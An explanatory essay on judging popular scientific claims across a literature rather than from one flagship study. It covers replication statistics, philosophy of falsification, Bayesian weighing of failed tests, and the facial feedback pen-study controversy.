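# Criticism of one study and assessment of a whole literature: how to judge a popular claim built on several papers

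## What does a popular scientific claim rest on?

A popular scientific claim is a statement that reaches the public as something research has shown, such as that a certain gene makes people prone to depression under stress, or that listening to Mozart sharpens spatial reasoning. It usually rests on a family of studies, a group of related papers in which different teams tested narrower versions of the idea and got results that did not fully agree. Public debate tends to focus on one of these papers, the flagship study, which is the one people cite and criticise most and is often the earliest.

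In a single-study critique, critics argue that the best-known study behind a claim is flawed, or that other researchers repeated it and failed to get the same result. Defenders reply that dozens of other papers support the claim. Neither argument settles much without a literature-level assessment, which means judging the claim from all the relevant studies and the biases likely to have shaped them.

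In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) searched the English-language press for coverage of 4,723 studies linking a risk factor to a disease. All of the studies had later been included in meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of several studies. Newspapers had reported 156 of them, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of those, or 48.7 percent. A study counted as confirmed if it agreed with the meta-analysis on whether there was an effect and in which direction, and if its effect was at most twice the pooled one. Of the 53 reported studies that were the first on their question, 34 percent were confirmed. Newspapers had published 234 articles about the 35 first studies that were not confirmed, and only four articles ever reported a refutation.

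Caspi and colleagues published a paper linking a gene to depression in *Science* in 2003, and 50 newspaper articles followed. Eleven later studies failed to find the same link, and Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found no coverage of them in their newspaper search. Four articles covered the 2009 analysis that pooled the evidence and contradicted the claim. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues treat that pooled result as the best estimate of the truth, which is open to challenge, but the coverage was lopsided either way. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a review that the US Congress asked for, attributes this habit to news values, which favor a surprising new paper over a slow accumulation of evidence.

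### Result, phenomenon, theory

A popular claim usually fails to distinguish between a result, a phenomenon and a theory, though any of them can be wrong without the others being wrong. A result is what one experiment found with particular people and a particular measure. A phenomenon is something that happens generally, in many people and places. A theory explains why it happens.

This division draws heavily on the philosophy of science. Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, separated data, such as photographs or reaction times, from phenomena, the stable features of the world for which data serve as evidence. (A result, as used here, is a summary of data.) Data can be wrong because someone misread a dial, transposed digits or committed fraud. Claims about phenomena can be wrong for subtler reasons, such as an uncontrolled background factor or a mistaken statistical analysis. Woodward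 argued that theories explain phenomena but generally not data, because data depend on too many local details of the equipment and the conditions that day.

Woodward's main example comes from physics. Researchers at CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction, in bubble chamber photographs. A team at NAL found it in discharges from electronic detectors. The data looked nothing alike, but both sets were evidence of the same phenomenon. Woodward expects a real phenomenon to be detectable in more than one way and to become easier to detect as methods improve. He also discusses Joseph Weber, who thought he had detected gravitational radiation in the vibrations of metal bars. Weber's data turned out not to be evidence of any phenomenon of interest, but general relativity, which predicts such radiation, did not depend on them.

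In an invented example, a psychologist recruits 40 students and randomly assigns half to take a ten-minute walk and half to sit in a waiting room. Everyone then learns a list of words. The result is that a day later the walkers recall 19 words on average and the sitters 15. The phenomenon would be that light exercise before study improves memory. The psychologist's theory is that walking increases blood flow to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The popular claim is the headline, "Walking makes you learn better".

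Suppose a critic shows that a study of exercise and recall found a difference only because an assistant mistyped several scores. That study no longer supports the claim that exercise affects recall. But if six other laboratories have run their own experiments on the question, the typing errors don't affect their data, and the claim has lost one of its seven supporting results.

Suppose instead that the data file is accurate, but the walkers took the memory test in a quiet office and the sitters took it in a noisy corridor. The walkers did recall more words, so the result stands, but it is now only weak evidence about the effect of walking. How much this weakens the case for the phenomenon depends on whether the other laboratories used the same arrangement of rooms.

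Or suppose a team repeats the experiment with a brain scanner and finds that the walkers remember more but their blood flow doesn't change. Perhaps walking just wakes people up. The blood flow theory is now in trouble, but a student with an exam coming still has reason to walk.

Researchers disagree about how much of a claim a failed repetition casts doubt on. The replication handbook of FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, describes two ways of reading one. People who start from the phenomenon assume that a finding generalises very little, so only a close repetition can cast doubt on it, while those who start from the theory assume that it holds very widely, so any failed test counts against it, however different the method. Both readings are defensible, but a defender cannot reasonably state the claim broadly to the public and then switch to the narrow reading whenever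 a test fails.

### The working vocabulary

The effect size (d) is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. In the walking study, if the students' scores have a standard deviation of 5 words, a difference of 4 words is d = 0.8.

With only 20 people in each group, chance in who was assigned to which group could have changed that figure a lot. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects most compatible with the data, here about 0.8 to 7.2 words. The "95 percent" describes the procedure, which over many valid uses produces intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

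The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if walking did nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Here it is about 0.016, and by convention researchers call a result "statistically significant" at 0.05 or below. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes the most common misreading, that there is a 1.6 percent chance that walking does nothing. The calculation assumes that walking does nothing, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. It also assumes that nobody picked this analysis because of its p-value. A large p-value does not show that there is no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one.

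Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. If walking truly adds 1.5 words (d = 0.3), the 40-student study has power of about 15 percent, and reaching the customary 80 percent would take about 350 students. Low power is common. The National Academies cite an analysis of 200 meta-analyses from psychology's leading review journal, in which only 8 percent of the studies had adequate power.

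Two filters affect which results reach readers. One is selective analysis, which means trying several ways of handling the data and reporting the one that worked. A psychologist who measures five unrelated outcomes has a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result even if walking affects none of them. Zwaan, Etz and colleagues point out in *Making Replication Mainstream* that researchers may do this without feeling that they are cheating, because the analysis that "worked" easily comes to look like the most sensible one. They quote a guide in which the psychologist Daryl Bem advised researchers to reorganise their data, temporarily drop participants who gave awkward results, and go fishing for something interesting. Preregistration, which means publicly fixing the method and analysis before seeing the data, prevents most of this.

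The other filter is publication bias, which means that positive results are more likely to be published. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, examined 200 papers and estimated that 89.6 percent of the claims in them had significant results. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true and every study had 80 percent power, only 80 percent of results would be expected to be significant.

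Researchers can test a claim again through direct or conceptual replication. A direct replication repeats the original method as closely as is practical, but it need not copy every detail. Zwaan and colleagues give the example of a study from the 1980s that asked people to name the capital of Germany. A repetition today would update the correct answer and still count as direct. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by a different method, such as using cycling instead of walking, or faces instead of words. Direct replications are good at exposing flukes, while conceptual replications are good at showing how widely an idea applies. When a conceptual replication fails, though, it is hard to tell whether the original result was a fluke or the new method was a poor test.

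Successful replications also need careful interpretation. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication can share a confound or a faulty measure, so their results can agree even though both have been misinterpreted. For example, laboratories that all put their sitting participants in a noisy corridor could replicate the walking result because of the noise.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. If a second walking study tested 400 people and found d = 0.2, pooling it with the original would give about 0.25. A meta-analysis normally uses whatever studies exist, so both filters can affect its result, and corrections for them are only partly effective. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run one planned experiment on a shared protocol and report all the results. Twenty laboratories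 testing 100 people each could measure the walking effect to within about 0.09 standard deviations either way, if the effect is the same everywhere.

### Why the flagship study is a poor guide

There is another way the walking study can mislead without anyone being dishonest. Any measured effect is part truth and part luck. Anyone who picks out results because they are large will mostly pick ones that luck has inflated. When someone measures again, luck is neutral on average, so the second figure tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

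In the walking study, with 40 students and the same spread of scores, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the expected direction is more than double the true effect, and the average one is about 0.8, which is what the psychologist reported. Researchers who repeat the study honestly should expect an effect of 0.3. If they also use 40 students, they will miss significance about 85 times in 100, and a newspaper could then report that the walking effect had failed to replicate, although the effect is real.

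An effect that reaches significance in a small, noisy study is likely to be exaggerated, because noise helped it reach significance. This is called the winner's curse, and it is worse when the true effect is smaller. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes the mistaken inference that an effect must be strong if even a small, noisy study found it significant. In simulations reported in *Big data approaches to decomposing heterogeneity across the autism spectrum*, a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations was overestimated by more than 300 percent on average when it came out significant in samples of 20 or 50.

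In *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019) compared 36 pooled effects from intelligence research with the first study in each line of work. Effects that shrank over time outnumbered effects that grew by about two to one, and the declines from the first study were about twice as large as the increases. First studies exaggerated more when they were small and reported large effects. Pietschnig and colleagues chose intelligence research because its studies are larger than is usual in psychology, so other areas may well fare worse. Tyner and colleagues successfully replicated about half of the papers they tested, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Some fall was to be expected because they had selected only positive claims. But roughly nine in ten claims were positive before they made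 that selection, which suggests that much of the selection had already happened.

Newspapers then make a further selection. For genes, brain measures and other risk factors that people cannot choose, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that newspapers covered 13.1 percent of first studies and 1.2 percent of follow-up studies. They covered none of the 174 first studies that had found no effect. Even among the covered studies of this kind in top journals, later evidence confirmed only 40.7 percent of the first studies, compared with 88.2 percent of the follow-up studies.

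So a reader should discount the effect reported by a flagship study even if nobody has criticized the study. It is harder to know by how much, and a smaller effect may still be real. Two of the declines that Pietschnig and colleagues mention ended differently. The correlation between brain volume and IQ weakened as studies accumulated but did not disappear, while the benefit of listening to Mozart was most likely an artefact from the start. In both cases, a critic could have correctly shown that the flagship study exaggerated the effect, but this would not have established whether the effect was real.

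### Two opposite errors

One error is to dismiss a claim because one paper behind it is bad. This ignores the other papers, and it is tempting because the paper under attack is usually the best known. The opposite error is to accept a claim because the list of papers behind it is long. The National Academies caution against the first error by advising that nobody take a single new contrary study as refuting a conclusion supported by "multiple lines of previous evidence." They also advise being wary of any serious decision based on one study, however promising, but this does not fully address the second error, because a long list of papers can be nearly as weak as a single one.

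If walking did nothing for memory and 400 teams tested it, about ten would find a significant benefit by luck. If only those ten published their results, the literature would consist of ten favourable papers. With selective analysis, far fewer than 400 teams would be enough to produce them. It therefore matters a great deal what counts as "multiple lines" of evidence. Thirty experiments that all tested the sitting group in a noisy corridor make one line of evidence, however many journals they appeared in, and a critic who found this problem in one of them would have good reason to check the other twenty-nine.

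## Can one failed experiment refute a research programme?

Suppose an eighth laboratory runs the walking experiment and finds that walkers and sitters remember the same number of words. Supporters of the idea could reply that perhaps the walkers walked too slowly, or the word list was so easy that everyone did well, or half the sitters had just cycled to the laboratory. Any of these would explain the failure and let supporters keep the claim that exercise helps memory. Critics will suspect that the supporters could have produced a similar list whatever the result.

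A failed experiment never refutes a theory by logic alone, but it can make the theory much less likely. How much less depends on how good the test was. The same is true of a research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a series of theories that share a core idea and that researchers revise as results come in.

### Which premise is false?

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Scientists do not derive predictions from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, the other things that must hold for an experiment to test the theory. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, set out the argument as a syllogism, which in words runs:

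1. If the theory is true and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the effect will appear.
2. The effect does not appear.
3. Therefore the theory is false, or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

The argument is valid, but logic alone can't tell us whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is false. In the walking experiment, the auxiliary assumptions include that ten minutes is long enough, that the word test measures memory, and that the assistants followed the instructions. They also include the assumption that nothing else relevant affected the result, which philosophers call the ceteris paribus clause (Latin for "other things being equal"). Nobody can check this completely, because nobody has a full list of what might be relevant.

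In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws but dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the Newtonian prediction, and Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun, to explain it. Nobody ever found one. The problem was in Newton's theory, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity in 1915. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way in both cases, and only later evidence showed that he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

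Psychologists have also been right to blame an auxiliary assumption. Earp and Trafimow recall that psychologists in the 1960s were alarmed to find that people's attitudes did not predict their behaviour. The psychologist Martin Fishbein suspected that the problem was how researchers measured attitudes. Once they fixed the measurement, they usually found strong correlations, at least between attitudes and intentions.

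### Popper, Lakatos and Meehl

Karl Popper, the philosopher who required scientific theories to be falsifiable, knew about this problem. Earp and Trafimow quote his remark that "no *conclusive* disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He replied that scientists need rules of conduct as well as logic. They should provisionally accept the auxiliary assumptions and count a bad result against the theory. They may blame an auxiliary assumption instead, but only if replacing it makes the theory and its assumptions together easier to test. Le Verrier's proposal for Uranus meets this condition because it gave astronomers a place to point their telescopes, which "something unknown is disturbing Uranus" would not have done.

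Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, thought that this still put too much weight on single tests. Every research programme, he wrote, grows in "a permanent ocean of anomalies". Scientists protect the core of the programme by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, and they are entitled to. He judged a programme by the results of these adjustments, calling it progressive if the revised theory accounts for the earlier failure and also makes new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain failures after the event. For Lakatos, a theory is falsified only when a rival can explain what it explained and successfully predict something more.

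This advice sets no time limit. A degenerating programme might always recover later, so Lakatos's distinction is easier to apply to the history of physics than to a live dispute.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a more usable test in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990). A theory deserves a defence if it has a good track record, which Meehl called money in the bank. It builds that record when researchers use it to predict something that would be a very strange coincidence if the theory were nowhere near the truth. Near misses count too, if the prediction was risky enough. Correctly predicting that walkers will remember more than sitters adds little, since some difference is likely anyway and has an even chance of favouring walkers. It would add much more if a psychologist correctly predicted that the benefit would peak at eleven minutes of walking and vanish by thirty.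 Meehl complained that psychologists mostly made weak predictions, which leaves little reason to defend their theories when a test goes badly.

Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*, argues that a failed replication can refute a theory on Popper's view, but only a particular hypothesis on Lakatos's. As Rubin reads him, Popper took theories to be universal statements that leave causes out, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Lakatos wanted theories to be causal, as in "being a swan causes whiteness". A black swan does not refute this, because some other cause may have interfered. Rubin concludes that Lakatos's followers have less reason to talk of a replication crisis.

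Lakatos called a hybrid position naive methodological falsificationism. A researcher tests a causal theory but agrees to treat the ceteris paribus clause as settled for the time being, so a failed test does refute the theory. Rubin objects that no scientist believes the clause. He quotes Meehl's remark that if psychologists had already identified every other influence on their results, there would be no obvious reason for their colleagues to still be doing research.

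Popular claims are nearly always causal. "Walking makes you learn better" can be true even if some sitters learn more than some walkers. On Rubin's account, then, no failed replication refutes such a claim. That is logically correct, but a reader can have reason to believe the claim less even without a refutation.

Trafimow (2025), in *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology*, argues that Popper, Lakatos and other philosophers gave too little thought to the opportunity cost of ignoring a result that contradicts a theory, meaning whatever researchers could have achieved by doing something else. He also doubts that lessons from the hard sciences carry over to psychology, where such results may deserve more weight. Meehl's test supports this view. Newton's laws had yielded precise, successful predictions for more than 150 years when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, and few psychological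 theories have a comparable record.

### Sharing the blame

We can use probabilities to divide the blame for a failed experiment between the theory and the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that before the experiment the theory has a probability of 0.60 of being true, and the auxiliary assumptions have a probability of 0.80 of all holding, independently of the theory. If the theory is true and the assumptions all hold, the effect appears with probability 0.95. Otherwise it appears by luck with probability 0.05. The experiment finds no effect, which could have happened in four ways.

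| | Probability before | Chance of a null result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliaries hold | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Theory true, auxiliaries fail | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.220 |
| Theory false, auxiliaries hold | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.304 | 0.587 |
| Theory false, auxiliaries fail | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.147 |

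The products add up to 0.518, the overall chance of a null result. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The theory is true in the top two rows, so its probability is now 0.046 + 0.220, or about 0.27. The auxiliaries hold in the first and third rows, so their probability has also dropped, from 0.80 to 0.63.

Now suppose that the test was doubtful from the start, and the auxiliaries had a probability of only 0.40. The prior probability that the theory and the auxiliaries both hold is then 0.24, and the prior probability that the theory is true but the auxiliaries fail is 0.36. The chance of a null result is (0.24 × 0.05) + (0.76 × 0.95) = 0.734. The chance of a null result with the theory true is (0.24 × 0.05) + (0.36 × 0.95) = 0.354. Dividing 0.354 by 0.734 gives about 0.48, so the same null result that lowered the theory's probability from 0.60 to 0.27 now lowers it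 only to 0.48.

How much a null result counts against a theory therefore depends on how much people trusted the test before they saw the result. A researcher might have given the auxiliary assumptions a probability of 0.80 before the test, then claimed after the null result that they never deserved more than 0.40. This change raises the theory's probability from 0.27 to 0.48, though the researcher has no evidence beyond the null result. The null result is itself a reason to trust the auxiliaries less, but the calculation that gave 0.27 already allows for that.

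The same arithmetic gives Meehl's test some backing. If the theory has an excellent record and starts at 0.95, with the auxiliaries back at 0.80, a null result lowers the theory to 0.82 and the auxiliaries to 0.29, so most of the blame falls on the auxiliaries. Astronomers were therefore reasoning sensibly when they suspected a missing planet before they suspected Newton's theory, including when they looked for one near Mercury.

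A positive result, by contrast, would have supported the theory almost as strongly in a doubtful test as in a trusted one. Had the effect appeared, the theory's probability would have risen to 0.96 with the trusted test and 0.92 with the doubtful one. This seems to justify researchers who celebrate successful conceptual replications and dismiss failed ones, provided false positives are rare. If selective analysis raises the chance of a false positive from 0.05 to 0.50, a success in the doubtful test raises the theory's probability only to 0.67. Earp and Trafimow quote a related complaint from Stéphane Doyen and colleagues that only successful conceptual replications get published.

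Failed replications can also accumulate. Earp and Trafimow imagine someone who admires a researcher and thinks one of the researcher's findings is 50 times as likely to be true as false. Ten laboratories then fail to replicate it. Each failure multiplies the odds by a number below 1, and the better the replication, the lower the number. With multipliers between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds fall from 50 to 0.54, so even the admirer should now think the finding is probably false.

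This multiplication works only if each failure provides independent evidence. In the first example above, a second null result from a test with its own, equally reliable auxiliaries would lower the theory's probability from 0.27 to 0.08. If the second laboratory relied on exactly the same auxiliaries, the probability would fall only to 0.23, and a hundred more null results from laboratories using those auxiliaries would leave it at about 0.23. By then it would be almost certain that either the theory or the shared assumption is false.

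Rubin argues that failed replications should not reduce confidence in a theory's core. On his reading of Lakatos, they should reduce confidence only that the programme is progressing, and only after the auxiliary hypotheses introduced to explain the failures have also failed. This may be good advice about what to work on, since somebody has to stick with an idea long enough to develop it, but it is poor advice about what to believe. In the example, someone could keep their confidence in the theory at 0.60 after a null result only if they had given the auxiliaries no chance of holding, which would have made the experiment pointless.

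### The pen and the smile

The facial feedback hypothesis is the idea that people's expressions influence their feelings, so that smiling makes them feel happier. The idea has roots in Darwin, but it is awkward to test. If an experimenter tells people to smile and then asks whether they are happy, they can guess the answer the experimenter wants.

In 1988 the psychologists Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper published an experiment designed to avoid this problem. They told participants that the study was about how people with injuries or disabilities manage tasks using unusual parts of the body. Some participants held a pen in their teeth, which pulls the face into something like a smile, and others held it with their lips, which produces a pout. With the pen still in place, they rated how funny some *Far Side* cartoons were, from 0 to 9. The average was 5.14 with the pen in the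 teeth and 4.32 with the pen in the lips. The experiment went into textbooks and became the best-known study supporting the claim.

To derive that prediction from facial feedback, though, a psychologist has to assume that the pen produces enough of a smile, that participants don't notice they are smiling, that the cartoons are moderately funny, and that nothing about the setting dampens people's reactions. Some of these assumptions had little support. Decades later, *Contrasting Experimentally Device-Manipulated and Device-Free Smiles* reported that nobody seemed to have checked whether holding an object in the mouth activates the muscles used in smiling.

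Strack volunteered the study for replication, and Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016) reported the outcome in *Registered Replication Report*. Seventeen laboratories followed one preregistered protocol, and the analysis included 1,894 people. The difference was 0.03 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.82 points in the original study. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction, about as many as chance would produce, and none found one as large as 0.82.

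Schimmack and Chen (2017) report that some psychologists took the failed replication as a challenge to Darwin's whole idea. But Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that their results do not invalidate the general hypothesis, because the pen procedure may be a weak test of it. By the calculation above, bad luck or one clumsy experimenter was very unlikely to explain the failure across seventeen laboratories. But all the laboratories put pens in people's mouths, so their results could show little about whether this was a good way to make people smile.

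They did damage the 1988 result, which had been less solid than its fame suggested. Schimmack and Chen relay the point that both experiments in the original paper reached significance only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so is easier to pass.

### The camera

Strack responded by pointing to differences between his study and the replications. Most of the laboratories had recruited psychology students, who might have known about the pen study. Cartoons that suited the 1980s might no longer work. The replicators had also pointed a video camera at participants to check how they held the pen, which might have made people self-conscious and less attentive to their own feelings.

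Members of the replication team replied point by point in a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *Musings on Preregistration*. They had pretested the cartoons, and participants' ratings were close to those of 1988. Strack had noted that the 14 laboratories using psychology students averaged d = −0.03 and the other three d = 0.16, but he had chosen that comparison after seeing the data. The expert who vetted the protocol had strongly recommended the camera. Strack had supplied materials and early advice but had declined to review the final protocol. The team pointed out that if they had left the camera out, he could have objected that nobody knew whether participants were holding the pen properly.

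The camera was, however, a testable hidden moderator, and Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) tested it in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*. They preregistered an experiment with 200 people in Israel, half with a camera in the room and half without. Without a camera, the teeth group rated the cartoons at 5.75 and the lips group at 4.92, a gap of 0.83 that almost exactly matches the original. With a camera, the gap was 0.06.

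That result supports the defence less strongly than it seems to. If the camera explains the failure, the gap should be reliably smaller with a camera than without one. The test of this difference gave p = 0.051 one-tailed, or about 0.10 on the usual two-tailed test. Noah and colleagues had calculated that they would need more than 120 people in each of the four groups to detect such a difference, but they had 50 per group. They regarded the effect without a camera as the important result. Without a reliable difference between the gaps, though, a chance result in the no-camera group explains the data nearly as well as the camera does. The replicators praised the study's openness and said they would still bet against the camera explanation.

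Later evidence has mostly supported them. Coles (2020), in *Face and Feeling*, reports that across the wider literature, effects were about as large in studies that openly recorded participants as in studies that did not. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* proposes a different way to reconcile the original study with the failed replication, which is that an audience strengthens the effect. Being recorded is not quite the same as having an audience, so both ideas could be true. But if defenders can explain the same failure by either too much observation or too little company, neither explanation deserves much credit until it has been tested separately and passed.

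### Beyond the pen

The pen was only one way of testing facial feedback. *A meta-analysis of the facial feedback literature* (Coles, Larsen and Lench, 2019) pooled 286 effects from 138 studies that manipulated people's expressions in various ways. The overall effect was significant, small and highly variable. An earlier version with the same title estimated it at d = 0.20.

The meta-analysis also helps to explain what happened to the pen study. Coles, Larsen and Lench separated studies of what people felt from studies of how they judged something else, such as the funniness of a cartoon. All three of their tests for publication bias showed signs of it in the judgement studies, and none did in the studies of feelings. The first experiment of 1988 asked for judgements of funniness, whereas the 2016 replicators asked how amused people felt. That should have been the safer measure, but they still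 found nothing. Tests for publication bias also often miss it, so a clean result does not prove that a literature is free of bias.

A multi-lab replication using one method had found no effect, and a meta-analysis of uncertain quality covering many methods had found a small one. Nicholas Coles, who led the meta-analysis, set up the Many Smiles Collaboration to settle the matter. He recruited believers, sceptics and people with no strong view. Strack joined as the advocate, and Phoebe Ellsworth, who had published an early failure to find the effect, joined as the critic. They agreed in advance on the conditions under which facial feedback should appear if it was real.

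Coles, March and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. The collaboration collected data online from 3,878 people in 19 countries, under the cover story that the study was about movement and mental arithmetic. Each person held a happy face and a neutral face for five seconds each, and rated their happiness after each pose on a scale from 1 to 7. One group copied photographs of smiling actors, another followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and a third group used the pen. Half of each group also saw pleasant pictures while posing. The main analysis kept only the 1,504 people who passed every check and showed no sign of having guessed the hypothesis.

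People who copied a smile were 0.49 points happier than when they held a neutral face, and people who moved the muscles on instruction were 0.40 points happier. For the pen task, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. There was no video recording this time, so a camera could not explain the result. The team had wrongly predicted that all three tasks would work about equally well.

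A defender of the pen effect can still point out that this version ran online, asked about happiness instead of amusement, and had participants hold the pen only briefly. When Coles and colleagues relaxed their exclusion rules, they found a small pen effect of 0.14, although they had said in advance that they would consider this a weaker test. Other studies also still find positive results. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, participants with a pen in their teeth rated happy faces more positively than participants with a pen in their lips, though there was no such difference for neutral or angry faces.

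These studies test different parts of the popular claim. After the 2016 replication and the pen condition of the 2022 study, little evidence remains for the original pen effect. The other two 2022 conditions are good evidence for the broader claim that posing a smile can slightly improve how people say they feel. They don't settle whether this happens even when people don't realise they are smiling, which was the idea that made the 1988 study exciting. People copying a photograph of a smile presumably know they are smiling, and may simply infer that they must be happy. Participants using the pen also said that their expression felt less like a genuine smile, so the pen may have failed because they were unaware of smiling or because they were barely smiling.

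The self-help version of the claim goes beyond these experiments, in which nobody smiled for longer than a few minutes. The gain from posing was about the same as from looking at mildly pleasant photographs. Many of the 2022 team doubted that posing would do much for anyone's well-being, since such photographs are not prescribed for that purpose either.

### Can any theory escape?

The obvious objection is that if supporters can always blame an auxiliary assumption, they never have to give up a theory. Lakatos admitted that, "given sufficient imagination", scientists can save any theory from refutation permanently. In the pen dispute, the psychologist Rolf Reber compared psychology to chemistry, where small impurities can spoil a reaction, and suggested that the replications might have been impure in a similar way. Schimmack and Chen replied that this risks becoming circular, because if a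 study counts as pure only when it finds the effect, no result can ever count against the theory.

They are right about impurities in general, but a specific impurity can be tested. Anyone who blames the camera has to predict what will happen when it is removed, whereas saying only that "something was different" predicts nothing. Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that anyone proposing a moderator should show that it changes the effect before assuming that it explains the failure. Lakatos similarly recommended testing the ceteris paribus clause by naming the other factors that might be at work and testing them one by one. Each factor that researchers rule out leaves fewer ways to explain the failure without faulting the theory.

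The timing of an objection also matters. Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens call late objections CARKing, for "critiquing after the results are known". A late objection can still be correct, since some flaws show only in the data, but a critic who knows the results will find flaws in whichever studies contradict their view. If Strack had approved the camera before the replication, he would have found it much harder to blame it afterwards. The Many Smiles team asked both sides to commit themselves beforehand, so it is hard to explain away either the failure of the pen task or the success of the other two.

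A change from the original method doesn't always weaken a failed replication. In a well-known experiment, John Bargh and colleagues found that people who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate this when they timed the walkers with laser beams, whereas the original team had used people with stopwatches. Earp and Trafimow argue that this difference makes the replication more convincing, because the experimenter's hopes can't affect the timing recorded by a laser beam.

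Finally, some of a programme's defences have to succeed. Le Verrier's did once, and so did Fishbein's, which made it reasonable to consider their later defences. The facial feedback programme has a mixed record. One suggestive experiment supports the camera explanation, but a good deal of evidence counts against it. The core prediction succeeded in a large preregistered test that sceptics had helped to design. By Meehl's standard this success supports the programme, but only a little, because "people will feel happier when they smile" is not a risky prediction. Defenders of ego depletion, the claim that willpower runs out with use, also blamed the task after a failed multi-lab replication. They too need a task that works when everyone has agreed on it beforehand.

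A successful defence usually narrows the claim. If the camera explanation had held up, the finding would have been that smiling makes cartoons funnier as long as nobody is filming. Supporters could reasonably have called that progress, but they would have had to stop telling the public, without qualification, that smiling makes people happier.

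## When does a flaw in one paper count against the others?

A flaw in one paper counts against the others to the extent that they are likely to share it. In the walking example, a noisy corridor would weaken every study that copied the setup, whereas mistyped scores would weaken only one.

### Private flaws, shared methods and shared premises

Some flaws affect only one paper, such as a coding error that drops half the participants or data that a researcher invented. Readers can set that paper aside and judge the claim on the remaining papers, although a fabricated trial may also have distorted any pooled result that included it. They should first check that the flaw is confined to one paper, because someone who invented one dataset may have invented others, and other teams may have used the same faulty code.

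When several papers use the same measure, task or analysis, a fault in that method affects all of them. Suppose the word test turns out to measure how awake people are rather than how well they remember. Every study that used it then loses most of its value as evidence about memory, while studies that used a different test keep theirs. Failed studies can share a method too, as the seventeen replications of the pen study did.

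A shared premise is an assumption about the world that all the studies make, whatever their methods. The walking studies assume that a ten-minute walk causes a change in the body that lasts long enough to affect learning. If physiologists showed that every such change fades before the word list appears, all the positive results would need another explanation, including those from laboratories with flawless methods. A critic can attack a premise without finding a mistake in any paper, but this is harder to argue because positive results from good studies are evidence for the premise.

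### Ten positive studies

Suppose ten studies have tested a claim and all ten support it. Each had a 0.80 chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false, so one positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

If the studies are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten positive results with a ratio of 16 each give 16 to the tenth power, or about 1.1 trillion. If a coding error invalidates one study, the other nine give 16 to the ninth power, or about 69 billion. Someone who had given the claim one chance in a million would still be almost certain of it.

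Now add a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten studies positive whether or not the claim is true. There are two ways to get ten positives, with the flaw or without it:

- If the claim is true, the probability is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80¹⁰) = 0.197.
- If the claim is false, the probability is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05¹⁰), which is barely more than 0.10.

The likelihood ratio is 0.197 divided by 0.10, or about 2. Someone who began with even odds should now give the claim a probability of about 66 percent.

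The ratio falls so far because ten false positives in a row are almost impossible by chance, so if the claim is false, the flaw is practically the only way to get ten positives. Even if the claim is true, ten studies with 80 percent power and no flaw would all succeed only 11 percent of the time. For someone who began with even odds on the claim, the ten positives raise the probability of the flaw from 10 percent to 67 percent.

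An eleventh positive study would lower the ratio slightly, to 1.8, whereas the first two positive studies alone would have given 6.6. Defenders would do better to investigate the flaw. If they reduced its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent, the ratio for the same ten studies would rise to about 12, and if they ruled it out, the ratio would return to 1.1 trillion. If a critic proved the flaw was present, the ratio would fall to 1, and the ten studies would provide no evidence for the claim.

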